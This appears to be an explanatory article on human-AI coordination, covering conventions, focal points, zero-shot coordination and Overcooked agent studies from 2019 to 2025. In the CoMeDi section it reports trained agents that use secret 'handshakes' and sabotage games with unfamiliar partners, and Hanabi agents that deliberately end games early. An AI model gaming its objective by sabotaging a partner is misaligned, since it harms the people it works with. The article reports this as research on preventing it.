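# Human-AI coordination: why an AI's actions must mesh with human conventions and expectations

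## What coordination is, and why good ways of acting can clash

Human-AI coordination is the field of AI research that studies machines sharing a task with people, such as a program that plays a cooperative card game with a human partner, a robot arm that hands someone a cup, or a car that merges into traffic. Besides acting well by its own standards, the agent (the program or robot that picks the actions) has to be predictable to people and interpret their actions as they mean them. Two partners who want the same result, and who each know a good way to get it, can still fail because they know different ways.

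### Two drivers on an unmarked road

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a simple model of this. Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep to their own left or their own right. If they make the same choice, they pass and each scores 1. Otherwise, they meet head-on and each scores 0.

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
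|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| First driver keeps right | 0 | 1 |

This is a common-payoff game because every outcome gives both drivers the same score. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Two cells of the table are Nash equilibria, the one where both drivers choose left and the one where both choose right. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each driver tosses a coin and they score 1/2 on average. Game theorists call the question of which equilibrium the players will reach "equilibrium selection".

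Skill does not settle which side the drivers should choose. Even if both have perfect eyesight, perfect reflexes and full knowledge of the table, the best choice for each is still whatever the other is about to do. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described what happens when two reasonable people try to solve this by reasoning about each other. The first driver puts herself in the second driver's place to work out what he will do. But he would be working out what she will do, so she has to imagine him imagining her, and so on. Lewis doubted that people often get past about the fourth level of this. More levels would not help anyway. If the first driver has some reason to believe that the second expects her on the left, she can reason from that belief to choosing left. But she cannot get the belief itself from the table, because left and right look exactly alike there.

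### Focal points and conventions

So the expectation must come from something other than the payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people base it on whatever stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with the idea of the focal point, an outcome that people choose because it stands out in a way the payoffs do not capture. In his best-known puzzle, someone has lost a friend in New York City and has to guess where the friend will go to meet.

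Schelling also ran experiments in which the subjects could not communicate and knew only that they all had the same description of the problem. According to Lewis, they often did much better than chance. Subjects could converge even on a uniquely bad option, provided that each would notice it, expect the others to notice it, and so on.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguished two ways an option can do this. An option has primary salience if it appeals to many people who are not thinking about strategy. It has secondary salience for a player who expects others to go by that appeal. Someone who doesn't particularly like red may still pick it because he guesses that other people like it. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* cites their experiments, among others, for the finding that labels guide players very effectively when every equilibrium pays everyone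 the same. Most of the experimental support comes from such games, where players have no conflict of interest. A person and a machine with one shared goal are in the same situation.

Focal points do require the players to find the same things conspicuous. Lewis saw the same requirement in precedent, which he treated as another source of salience, because an option stands out if it worked last time. His telephone example shows how much this assumes. Yesterday Ann rang Ben, the line went dead, and Ann rang back. Today Ben rings Ann and the line goes dead again. Yesterday's precedent fits both the rule "Ann rings back", which means Ann should ring, and the rule "the original caller rings back", which means Ben should. Lewis thought people get by because they have learned that they mostly notice and ignore the same analogies. A program's partner can't rely on this if the program has learned from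 quite different experience.

When a regularity of this sort settles in, Lewis called it a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition in five clauses. In some recurring situation:

1. everyone conforms to the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
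4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. there is another regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer all to follow, provided that at least all but one followed it.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the example that some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek. It describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view in philosophy.

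Philosophers have attacked nearly every part of Lewis's account of convention, and two of the objections reviewed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bear on machines. Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees, since some solutions are much more likely to emerge than others. The less arbitrary a convention is, the more likely an agent is to arrive at it without being told. Margaret Gilbert objects that conventions concern what people ought to do as well as what they do. Lewis had anticipated something like this. He argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people tend to respond with reproach or distrust when they see someone break one. On that view, an agent that breaks a convention may do badly in that round and also be trusted less by its partner in the next.

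### Self-play, and two game trees

A common way to train an agent for a game is self-play, in which the agent controls both players and improves both by trial and error. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the aim as finding the pair of policies (π¹, π²) that maximises J(π¹, π²). A policy is a player's rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed, and J is the pair's expected joint score. Self-play has produced superhuman play in purely competitive games, including chess, Go and poker.

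Those are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. All equilibria of such a game give a player the same expected score, and a strategy from one equilibrium is still safe against a strategy from another. A self-play agent therefore needs to find only one equilibrium, whichever one its opponent plays. On the road, however, a driver who follows the "left" equilibrium scores 0 on meeting one who follows the "right" equilibrium.

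Mistakes also count differently. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees. In each tree, the agent moves left or right, the person then moves left or right, and the branch they reach has a score.

In both trees, the agent wrongly assumes that the person will play optimally. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the worst case and goes right, where the person's best reply is left and would give the agent 3. The person mistakenly goes right too, so the agent gets 7, more than it had planned for. In the common-payoff tree, the agent goes left because the best reply there would give both of them 8. The person again picks the wrong branch, and both get 1, the lowest score in the tree.

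Mixed teams of people and agents trained by methods like self-play had done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, which was some evidence that such agents could coordinate with people. Carroll and colleagues answered that the agents' individual ability might explain this success without any real coordination, and they built a test around the cooking game Overcooked to check.

The person in the second tree makes a mistake, but neither driver on the unmarked road does. An agent trained through self-play can fail in both situations, because its training partner always gave the best reply and, when several replies were equally good, the one the agent had learned to handle.

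### How sure of the partner is sure enough

The common-payoff tree invites a calculation. Call the agent's ambitious choice plan A. It pays 8 if the partner plays its part and 1 if not. Suppose there is also a safe plan that pays 5 whatever the partner does (the 5 is invented for the example). Let p be the probability that the partner plays its part. Plan A is better on average only if

8p + 1(1 − p) > 5

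which gives 7p > 4, or p > 4/7, about 57 per cent. If the partner complies half the time, plan A averages 4.5 and the agent should play safe. At 90 per cent it averages 7.3 and the agent should go ahead. An agent that has only ever met its own copy has in effect set p to 1, and on that assumption the safe plan never looks worth learning.

Lewis made similar calculations. A driver should keep left if she is more than 50 per cent confident that the other driver will. But in another of his games, one option pays 3 if both players choose it and −26 to a player who chooses it alone. The other option is safer, paying 1 if both choose it and 0 if only one does. A player should try for the 3 only if she is more than 90 per cent confident that the other player will too, so at 80 per cent she should choose the safer option.

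Coordination gets harder with more partners. Lewis imagined a millionaire who will divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10. If even one does not, the millionaire keeps whatever he has received. Lewis would have kept his $10. Even if each of the other 999 men independently had a 99 per cent chance of paying, the chance that all of them would pay is about one in 23,000.

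### Partners the agent has never met

A self-play score, which an agent gets when paired with its own copy, cannot reveal any of this. Suppose an engineer trains agents for the road game in many separate runs, and half the runs settle on left and half on right. Every agent scores a perfect 1 with its copy, but agents paired at random from different runs match only half the time, for an average of 0.5. Testing agents with partners from separate training runs is called cross-play. With ten interchangeable options instead of two, as in a lever-pulling game that Hu and colleagues describe, the average would fall to 0.1. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) calls the private arrangements that form within a run "arbitrary handshakes".

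Hu and colleagues turned the cross-play situation into a research problem called zero-shot coordination. Loosely, the term means working well with a partner never met in training. In their strict version, several designers build agents separately and have to choose a learning method. They may agree beforehand on that method, but not on what the agents will do. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different firms that have to deal with one another in new traffic situations every day. In the strict version, the agents play once with fixed policies, so they can't learn about each other. They can't use focal points either, because those depend on labels that mean something to both sides, and the agents are assumed to share none.

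Ad hoc teamwork is an older and wider problem. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, introduced it with the example of a bicycle accident in a foreign park. The bystanders all want to help, but they don't know one another, don't all speak the same language, and don't know who has a phone or knows first aid. The paper challenged the field to build an agent that could join such a group. It also used the example of pick-up football, where a good player who joins strangers quickly sees whether to take the centre of the field or a supporting role.

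They also proposed a test for comparing two agents as ad hoc teammates. It starts with a pool of teammates, each of which belongs to at least one team that can do the job to a minimum standard. The tester draws a competent team from the pool, replaces one random member with the agent, and records the team's score. The tester then puts a rival agent in the same position and records that score. The agent with the higher total over many tasks is the better ad hoc teammate. The agent may know what is in the pool, but not which teammates it will get. It also has no control over how they behave, which *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists among the defining assumptions of ad hoc teamwork.

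In strict zero-shot coordination, the partner comes from the same training method and the policies stay fixed, whereas in ad hoc teamwork the teammates may come from anywhere and the agent typically learns about them as it plays. Not all researchers separate the two this way. Mirsky and colleagues count zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents always receive identical rewards. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) notes that the exact formulation of zero-shot coordination is in dispute.

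A human partner fits the strict definition badly, since the agent's training method did not produce that person. A high cross-play score shows that agents from one method agree with each other, but they could all agree on something that no person would do. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* still defends the strict problem as a stepping stone towards coordinating with people, arguing that it brings out the basic principles of coordination. It also criticizes ad hoc teamwork when the pool consists of self-play agents, because in some games few of the policies that do well with their own copies are useful for coordinating with anyone else. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) questions the strict problem because agents that meet in the real world may not have common knowledge of their task.

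In principle, a more direct route would be to predict accurately what a person will do in any situation. Hu and colleagues point out that coordinating with people would then only require learning a best response, the policy that scores highest against those predicted actions. When they wrote, most research on predicting human choices dealt with very simple settings, such as small games with a single decision, and not with long tasks in which each partner sees only part of the situation.

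## Overcooked, 2019: agents trained with copies of themselves meet people

Carroll and colleagues wanted a shared task in which coordination was difficult but the learning algorithms of the day still worked well. They found no existing environment designed to make coordination difficult, so they built one from Overcooked, a video game in which players control chefs who cook and serve dishes together. Their version is a small grid with two cooks, and the only objects are onions, dishes and soups. To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, which then cooks for 20 timesteps. A player then puts the soup in a dish and takes it to the serving counter, which earns both players 20 points. At each timestep, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Both players can see the whole kitchen, and in the tests they had 400 timesteps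 to serve as many soups as they could.

There are five kitchens, and each one gives the cooks something different to sort out:

| Layout | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed than the other for some of the jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to get past each other on a loop between two opposite corners |
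| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the middle counter works better than carrying them around it, which isn't obvious |

Carroll and colleagues give an example of the trouble this can cause. A person is standing near a cooked soup and a supply of dishes, while the agent is facing a pot that still needs an onion. The kitchen's layout makes the person better placed to fetch onions and the agent better placed to deliver soups, so the best plan is for the person to add the missing onion while the agent serves the soup. But the person looks as if they are about to pick up a dish and serve the soup themselves. An agent that expects the person to play optimally will keep walking towards its own dishes, so both cooks end up fetching a dish for the same soup.

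### The agents

Three of the agents were trained without any data from human play. The first learned by self-play, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a neural network by trial and error to earn more reward. Preparing a soup takes many steps, so the agents also got small rewards for useful moves, such as putting an onion in the pot, which were gradually reduced to zero during training.

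The second agent came from population-based training. Carroll and colleagues trained three networks, pairing each with the others. After each round, they replaced the worst performer with a copy of the best and slightly changed some of the copy's training settings. An agent trained this way has played with a few different partners, so one might expect it to cope better with a new one.

The third agent used planning instead of learning. It computed a near-optimal joint plan for both cooks, took the first step of its own part, observed what its partner had done, and then planned again from there.

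For the other agents, Carroll and colleagues needed records of people playing. They recruited pairs of players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and threw out games that were too short or in which the pair scored less than one person could have managed alone. That left between 12 and 17 games for each layout. They then used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person did in each recorded situation. The resulting clone plays by choosing actions with the probabilities it has learned. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that a clone takes a random action after three timesteps in the same position.

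Carroll and colleagues were most interested in an agent that learned by reinforcement learning with a clone as its partner. The learning algorithm treated the clone's moves as part of the environment, so the agent learned an approximate best response to the clone. Agents that started out with a competent clone often learned to let it do the cooking, since that earned reward too. So on every layout except Forced Coordination, where a clone can't score alone, they began training with self-play and gradually switched to the clone. They also built a planner that took the clone's moves into account.

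### Why there had to be a second clone

Carroll and colleagues split the human games at random into two groups and trained a clone on each. The agent trained with one clone and was tested with the other, a human proxy that stood in for people. If the same clone had been used for both, the agent could have done well by learning the quirks of that one network.

This is a fair precaution, but the two clones were still similar, because they had the same design and learned from games in the same batch. Carroll and colleagues thought the training clone was very likely closer to the proxy than to a real person. On the first three layouts in the table, most of the clones scored about as well as an average person, but on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they did significantly worse.

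Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the proxy, to estimate how well any agent could do with that partner. They called this the gold standard. The proxy plays worse than a trained agent, so a team that includes it will score lower than two self-play agents however well the pair coordinates. A self-play agent's lower score with the proxy is therefore weak evidence of poor coordination unless it also falls short of the gold standard.

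### Results with the proxy

The self-play and population-trained agents did extremely well with partners like themselves. With the proxy, they scored so much lower that they struggled to match the plain clone, which only imitated people, and they fell far short of the gold standard. The agent trained with a clone did much better than either of them and came closer to the gold standard.

The planners showed a similar pattern, though Carroll and colleagues could run them on only two layouts. The joint planner beat the self-play agents when it played with its own copy, but fell far below the gold standard when it played with the proxy. Much of that drop seemed to come from the planner's assumption that its partner would take the shortest route without hesitation, when people play much more slowly. A planner that knew the proxy's exact policy did well. One that used the training clone as an approximate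 model of the proxy did much worse, although an approximate model had been enough for the learning agent. This planner got stuck in loops, which lasted for the rest of the game because both partners always chose their single most likely action.

### Results with people

Sixty people then played with the agents over the internet. In this between-subjects study, each person played with only one kind of agent: self-play, population-trained or clone-trained. Everyone played all five layouts in the same order.

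The clone-trained agent scored highest overall. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, gave F(2,224) = 6.49 with p < .01. In follow-up comparisons, the clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). In some kitchens, people scored significantly more with the clone-trained agent than pairs of people did together.

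The clone-trained agent beat both rivals on three layouts and roughly matched the better of them on the other two. Carroll and colleagues guessed that the quality of the clone explained the difference. On Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of people, so an agent trained with it still had the wrong expectations.

In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) trained agents to work in many kitchens, whereas each 2019 agent had learned only one. When paired with simulated people, agents trained with an ordinary clone scored lower than self-play agents. The researchers then improved the clone by training a network through self-play in many kitchens before adjusting it to the human games. Since the network had already learned to cook, it only had to learn from the scarce human data how people depart from good play. Agents trained with this better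 clone scored higher than the self-play agents.

The 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues should also be read with some caution. One conference reviewer noticed that the error bars in the main chart were clearly separate on only two layouts. Another worried that the fixed order of the kitchens could have affected the results, since people get better at the game with practice. Many participants, knowing that their partner was an AI, spent their games watching it or getting in its way rather than trying to cook, apparently to find out where it would fail. Carroll and colleagues removed these games and some broken ones, 41 in total. With all the data included, the clone-trained agent's lead over the self-play agent just missed statistical significance (p = .06).

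The experiment with people points the same way as the simulations but much less firmly. The two sets of scores also come from slightly different agents, because Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings after the study and reran only the simulations. Researchers have since trained much better Overcooked agents, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) still uses all five kitchens.

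### The pot, the ring and the blocked corner

Carroll and colleagues also watched the games to see how the agents failed, though they present their observations as speculative. The Asymmetric Advantages layout has two pots. The self-play agents had learned to use only the top one, while people used both. When a person decided to fill the bottom pot, the agent waited for them to deliver a soup from the top one, even though there was useful work to do at the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used whichever pot suited the situation.

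In Coordination Ring, the cooks can go around the loop clockwise or anticlockwise. For any given part of the job, the self-play and population-trained agents usually went in only one direction. People had no such preference, so they often walked into the agent, which kept pushing until they gave way. When the clone-trained agent was carrying a dish to collect a soup, it took the shorter path even if a person was in it, but when it was carrying onions, it tended to go whichever way the person had left free.

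People adapted to these habits during the game. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent that had just picked up a soup always went right and then down to deliver it, even if a person standing in the top right corner blocked the way. It could have avoided them by going down first and then right. People learned to keep out of the corner.

The proxy could not adapt to its partner as people could, because it chose its actions from the current state of the kitchen and had no memory of the agent's earlier behavior. This may be one reason the self-play agents did less badly with people than with the proxy, since people could make up for some of the agents' rigidity. The clone-trained agent had less to gain from human adaptation because people had less to get used to. It also had no chance to learn how to make use of a partner who adapts, since its training partner never changed how it played during a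 game, however often the agent blocked it.

### Conventions, or just unfamiliar situations?

These failures may not all be clashes of convention. Carroll and colleagues noted that a clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with one encounters a wider variety of situations. They suggested that this variety may be why training with a clone helps, regardless of whether the clone resembles a person.

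The two explanations fit different failures. The failure in the ring looks like a matter of convention, since clockwise and anticlockwise both work as long as the cooks agree. The failure with the pots is less clearly about convention. An agent that has never seen a soup cooking in the bottom pot may not know what to do about it. If it had practised in kitchens where that pot was full, it could have served the soup without any agreement with its partner.

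Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents did badly simply because people put them in unfamiliar situations. Their first reason was that population-based training, which is supposed to make agents more robust, hadn't helped. This is rather weak evidence, because the population had only three members. Their second reason is better. The joint planner also did badly with the proxy, even though no situation is unfamiliar to a planner, which works out its moves afresh from wherever it is. But the planner did badly largely because it expected its partner to move at full speed, which is a false belief about the partner and not much of a convention. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that reinforcement learning over a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost score.

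Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, tried to widen agents' practice by starting training games from situations taken from recorded human play. The agents' training partners were models of people. To test the agents, they wrote a set of small problems with an obvious right answer. In one, the partner stops moving and the agent has to take over their work. In another, far too many things are lying on the counters and the agent has to carry on as normal. The varied starts raised the agents' scores on these problems, though no agent scored above 65 per cent. With a separate set of simulated partners, average reward stayed the same for agents trained with clones of human players and fell for agents trained with a hand-built model of human reasoning. Because all these agents had trained with a model of a person, the result doesn't show what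 wider practice would do for agents that had only trained with themselves.

### What OvercookedV2 found

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) took up that question. They first tried the agents in the online demo of the 2019 work. Even in Cramped Room, the agents stopped making progress if a person put dishes on several counters. They stood in corners, or kept putting an onion down and picking it up again. The agents in the demo included clone-trained ones, and they knew how to do every step needed for another soup.

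A toy game shows how an agent can fail like this without any clash of conventions. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of N buttons, each wired to two bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights up for a dog. Bob can always guess correctly by checking whether the lit bulb's number is even or odd, so the two don't need to agree on a button. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play. Each pair did well together, but the Bobs failed with unfamiliar Alices, who pressed buttons that lit bulbs the Bobs had not learned to read. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice.

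Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the trouble in Overcooked is of this sort. For each layout, they trained ten agents in the usual way and ten more with varied starting points. To get those starting points, they repeatedly paired the agents in the second group with one another and saved every tenth situation. Each agent in that group then began its training games from situations picked at random from those saved. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves, so they could not settle on a convention with one another. The scores below are averages.

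| Layout | Usual training: own copy | Usual training: other agents | Gap | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: other agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

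Two of the kitchens had hardly any gap to begin with. In the other three, the varied starts greatly raised the scores with other agents, and none of the pairings failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of situations accounts for most of the gap, so the original Overcooked is not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination. They argue that this is to be expected because both cooks see everything, so neither has information that the other needs. At any moment each can work out a good joint plan from the current state of the kitchen, and they clash only if they pick plans that are incompatible right then.

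"Most of the gap" slightly overstates the result for Coordination Ring, where 71 of the original 118 points remain. This is partly because some of the agents with varied starts found faster methods and scored around 300 with their own copies, which widens the gap without making any agent a worse partner. Still, the largest remaining gap is in this kitchen, where the cooks have to agree on a direction, as one would expect if conventions play some part there.

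These are all cross-play scores, though, so they cannot show whether the agents share a convention that people don't follow. Asymmetric Advantages may be such a case. The agents lose nothing when paired with each other in that kitchen, but the 2019 self-play agents waited at the top pot there while people filled the bottom one. So the 2019 finding that self-play agents make poor partners for people still holds, but the explanation has to change. Many of the failures probably came from agents handling unfamiliar situations badly, and only some, such as the collisions on the ring, came from a conflict between two workable conventions.

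### Kitchens where agreement matters

Conventions matter more when one cook knows something the other doesn't. Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to create that situation. It has several ingredients and recipes, the cooks can see only part of the kitchen, and a display shows the current recipe only to a nearby cook.

In one of the new layouts, one cook can see the recipe and the other has to prepare the soup. The first cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to their partner, but the team loses points each time. Self-play agents avoided the penalty by developing signals, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. These signals worked with a copy, but an agent from another training run hadn't learned them, and such pairs would repeatedly stall or deliver the wrong soup. In the simplest version of this layout, self-play agents averaged 154 points with their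 copies and −55 with other agents. Varied starting points barely changed the first score (156) and raised the second only to −17.

They helped much more in a layout where a cook has to infer the recipe from what the partner puts in the pot. The average score with other agents rose from 36 to 112, compared with 170 when agents were paired with copies of themselves. So some of the trouble comes from a lack of practice, even when information is hidden. Gessler and colleagues also tested two methods designed for unfamiliar partners, and neither closed the gap on the new layouts.

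Carroll and colleagues had suggested another way to separate the explanations: train a single agent to work in any kitchen. Such an agent couldn't rely on one pot or one direction, so self-play might push it towards the same general habits that people have. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar experiment in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different solvable kitchens. Their agents practised only with copies of themselves. When paired with people, they scored higher than agents from population-based training, and people rated them as better partners than all the other agents in the study. This counts against the idea that an agent needs to see human play to work with people in Overcooked. Agents trained across many kitchens can still play differently from one another. *Unifying Partner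 and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) gives an example from Counter Circuit in which such agents, each standing below the right-hand pot with an onion in hand, differed in what they tended to do next.

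## Overcooked since 2021: training for unknown partners without human data

The clone-trained agents of 2019 depended on recordings of people, which cost money to collect. From 2021, researchers tried to train agents that worked at least as well with people, but without using recordings. They looked for simulated partners varied enough that a real person's behaviour would not differ too much from what the agent had encountered in training.

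### Fictitious Co-Play

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) presents Fictitious Co-Play, a method that prepares an agent for two ways a new partner can differ from what it expects. The partner may follow another convention, such as stepping left when the agent expected a step right, or may be much less skilled than any partner the agent has met.

Strouse and colleagues began by training 32 agents separately through self-play. The agents differed only in their networks' random starting values, but because they never played together, they could settle on different conventions. The researchers saved copies of each agent during training, known as checkpoints, and kept three: the untrained network, the network when it earned about half of its final reward, and the finished network. This gave them 96 partners from 32 training runs that they needed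 anyway.

They then trained a new agent by reinforcement learning to score as highly as possible with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners' networks stayed fixed, so the new agent had to do all the adapting. Unlike the 2019 clones, it had a memory of the game so far, so it could change its play after seeing what its partner did.

A checkpoint is not really a model of a human beginner, since an untrained network acts more or less at random and few people do that for long. But weak partners of any kind cause the agent similar problems: onions don't arrive, someone blocks the way, and a pot stays half full. An agent that has practised only with experts has never dealt with these. In the tests with humans, Strouse and colleagues noticed that people spent little time moving. Agents trained through ordinary self-play would hardly have seen this before, whereas Fictitious Co-Play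 agents had trained with partners like that.

The checkpoints mattered a great deal. Strouse and colleagues trained a second version of the agent with only the 32 finished partners and compared it with the original. The figures are average deliveries per game across the five kitchens.

| Partner in the test | Trained with checkpoints | Trained without checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
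| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The number of training runs mattered much less. With only four runs and their checkpoints (12 partners), the agent still averaged 8.4 deliveries with the proxy, well above the 4.7 it averaged after training with 32 experts. Going from 32 runs to 128 added almost nothing (10.8). These results bear on the question that the 2019 results left open. The 32 experts had whatever variety of conventions separate runs produce, yet training with them left the agent badly prepared. Much of what it lacked was practice with partners who do the job poorly, which fits what Gessler and colleagues later found about unfamiliar situations.

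Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online for the human study. Each person played 20 one-minute games with different kinds of agent and earned ten cents for every dish served. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly. The study compared the Fictitious Co-Play agent with a self-play agent, an agent from a group of 32 that had trained together, and an agent trained with a clone as in 2019. The Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more dishes with people than any of the others (p < .001 in each case), and it did no worse than any of them in any kitchen. The clone-trained agent again beat the self-play agent.

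People's preferences showed the same pattern, but less strongly. They clearly preferred the new agent to the self-play agent (p < .001), but their preference for it over the clone-trained agent was only narrowly significant (p = .047).

The Fictitious Co-Play agent did not have the earlier habit of waiting at one pot. In kitchens with two pots, it chose the pot it used more about 55 per cent of the time, close to the balance people showed, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. It also moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it bumped into people less. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant gave way.

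It is less certain that the study shows that human data is unnecessary. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen, fewer than half as many as in 2019, and built the training clone from half of that material. They report that their clones, like those of 2019, did worse in two of the kitchens. Fictitious Co-Play therefore beat an agent that had learned from a few recordings, and it remains open how well an agent could do with more human data or better use of it.

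### Partners that really differ

Fictitious Co-Play gets its variety of conventions by chance. If most training runs settle on the same convention, more runs will add little, and Strouse and colleagues expected that a more complicated game might need an unrealistically large pool of partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) therefore searched for different conventions deliberately.

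This requires a measure of difference. Earlier methods rewarded agents for choosing different actions in the same situation. That can be misleading, because coordination depends on whether two ways of working clash, and different actions don't always clash. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of two pairs of cooks who divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. A cook could switch pairs without any problem, so an agent that has practised with the first pair gains little from the second.

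Sarkar and colleagues measured this with cross-play scores. Suppose that the pool already holds some conventions and a new one, πₙ, is a candidate. Its value to the pool depends on

J(πₙ, πₙ) − max J(πₙ, π*)

where J is the expected score of a pair and the maximum is over all the conventions π* already in the pool. The first term is the new convention's score with its own copy. The other is its score with whichever existing convention suits it best. To take some invented numbers, a convention that scores 200 with itself and 190 with its best match adds only 10. One that scores 180 with itself and 40 with its best match adds 140, even though it is a slightly worse way to cook. If a person happens to cook that way, nothing already in the pool would have prepared the agent for it.

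Training an agent to make this difference large can cause a problem. The new agent earns points for each soup it makes with its own copy and loses points for each soup it makes with existing partners. It could keep those cross-play scores low by finding a truly different way to work. But it could also cook in the usual way with its copy and ruin the game with anybody else, for which it only needs to find out who its partner is.

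Sarkar and colleagues illustrate this with a cook who puts a plate in a strange place at the start of the game. A copy of the cook picks the plate up, but a stranger keeps fetching onions. If the plate is still there, the cook sabotages the game, for example by doing nothing for the rest of it. They call the opening move a handshake. It barely hurts the pair's play when the cook is matched with its copy, so self-play training doesn't discourage it. The pool then fills up with agents that seem to have incompatible conventions but may all cook in the same way, and practising with saboteurs does little to prepare an agent for playing with people. Similar training had produced sabotage in the card game Hanabi, where agents deliberately played unplayable cards to end the game early.

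To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues added mixed-play, in which some training games open with a mixture of self-play and cross-play moves. At a random moment, and without any signal, the game switches to pure self-play, and every soup counts in the agent's favour. The plate may be lying untouched because a stranger controlled the partner during the opening, so an agent that gives up when it sees the plate now loses points. Because the agent can no longer tell from the state of the kitchen whether soups count for or against it, it does better to keep cooking. A low cross-play score then has to come from a real difference in how the two cooks work.

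Sarkar and colleagues named the whole method CoMeDi. They used the resulting pool to train one agent, which learned both to play well with a copy of itself and to imitate the moves of every convention in the pool. People who played Overcooked with this agent scored higher and thought better of their partner than they did with agents trained by ordinary self-play or by a method that rewards different actions. Sarkar and colleagues also report that the agent surpassed human-level performance. The main comparison did not include methods that learn from human recordings, so it did not settle the question left open by Fictitious Co-Play.

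### A model that produces new partners

A pool of agents contains only a finite number of partners. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used such a pool to train a model that can generate partners outside it. Their method, GAMMA, can learn from recorded games between simulated agents, between people, or both.

The model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder condenses a player's moves from a whole game into a short list of numbers, z. The decoder predicts the player's next move from z and the player's own history up to that point. Training makes these predictions more accurate while keeping the values of z close to a standard bell-curve distribution. Researchers can then draw a new z from that distribution and have the decoder play as that partner. The numbers have no preassigned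 meanings, but Liang and colleagues think of them as capturing traits such as style, skill and reaction speed.

The agent then learns by reinforcement learning, with a newly drawn partner for each game. Its aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E[V(π, μ_z)]

where μ_z is the decoder playing with a particular z, V is the pair's expected score, with later rewards counting slightly less, and E is the average over values of z. Because the model can blend the strategies it has seen, it covers some of the ground between them. Liang and colleagues argue that human play is more likely to fall within this larger range than to match one of the original agents. Nothing guarantees that every blend makes sense, of course. A partner halfway between clockwise and anticlockwise might simply dither.

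A small number of human recordings can narrow the range of partners the method generates. Liang and colleagues run the recordings through the encoder, see which values of z come out, and draw new partners mostly from that region. The model doesn't need the recordings to learn how to cook, because it can learn that from simulated games. Yang, Carroll and Dragan had reduced their need for human data in a similar way with their improved clone.

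In tests with people, GAMMA raised scores whether its model had learned from simulated agents or from human games. It improved on Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi even when it started from the same pools of partners. Contrary to earlier published results, Liang and colleagues also found that training on human data was highly effective, especially in a new, more complex kitchen. This weakens the 2021 case for leaving out human recordings, which are still expensive but may well make an agent trained on them a better partner.

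### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

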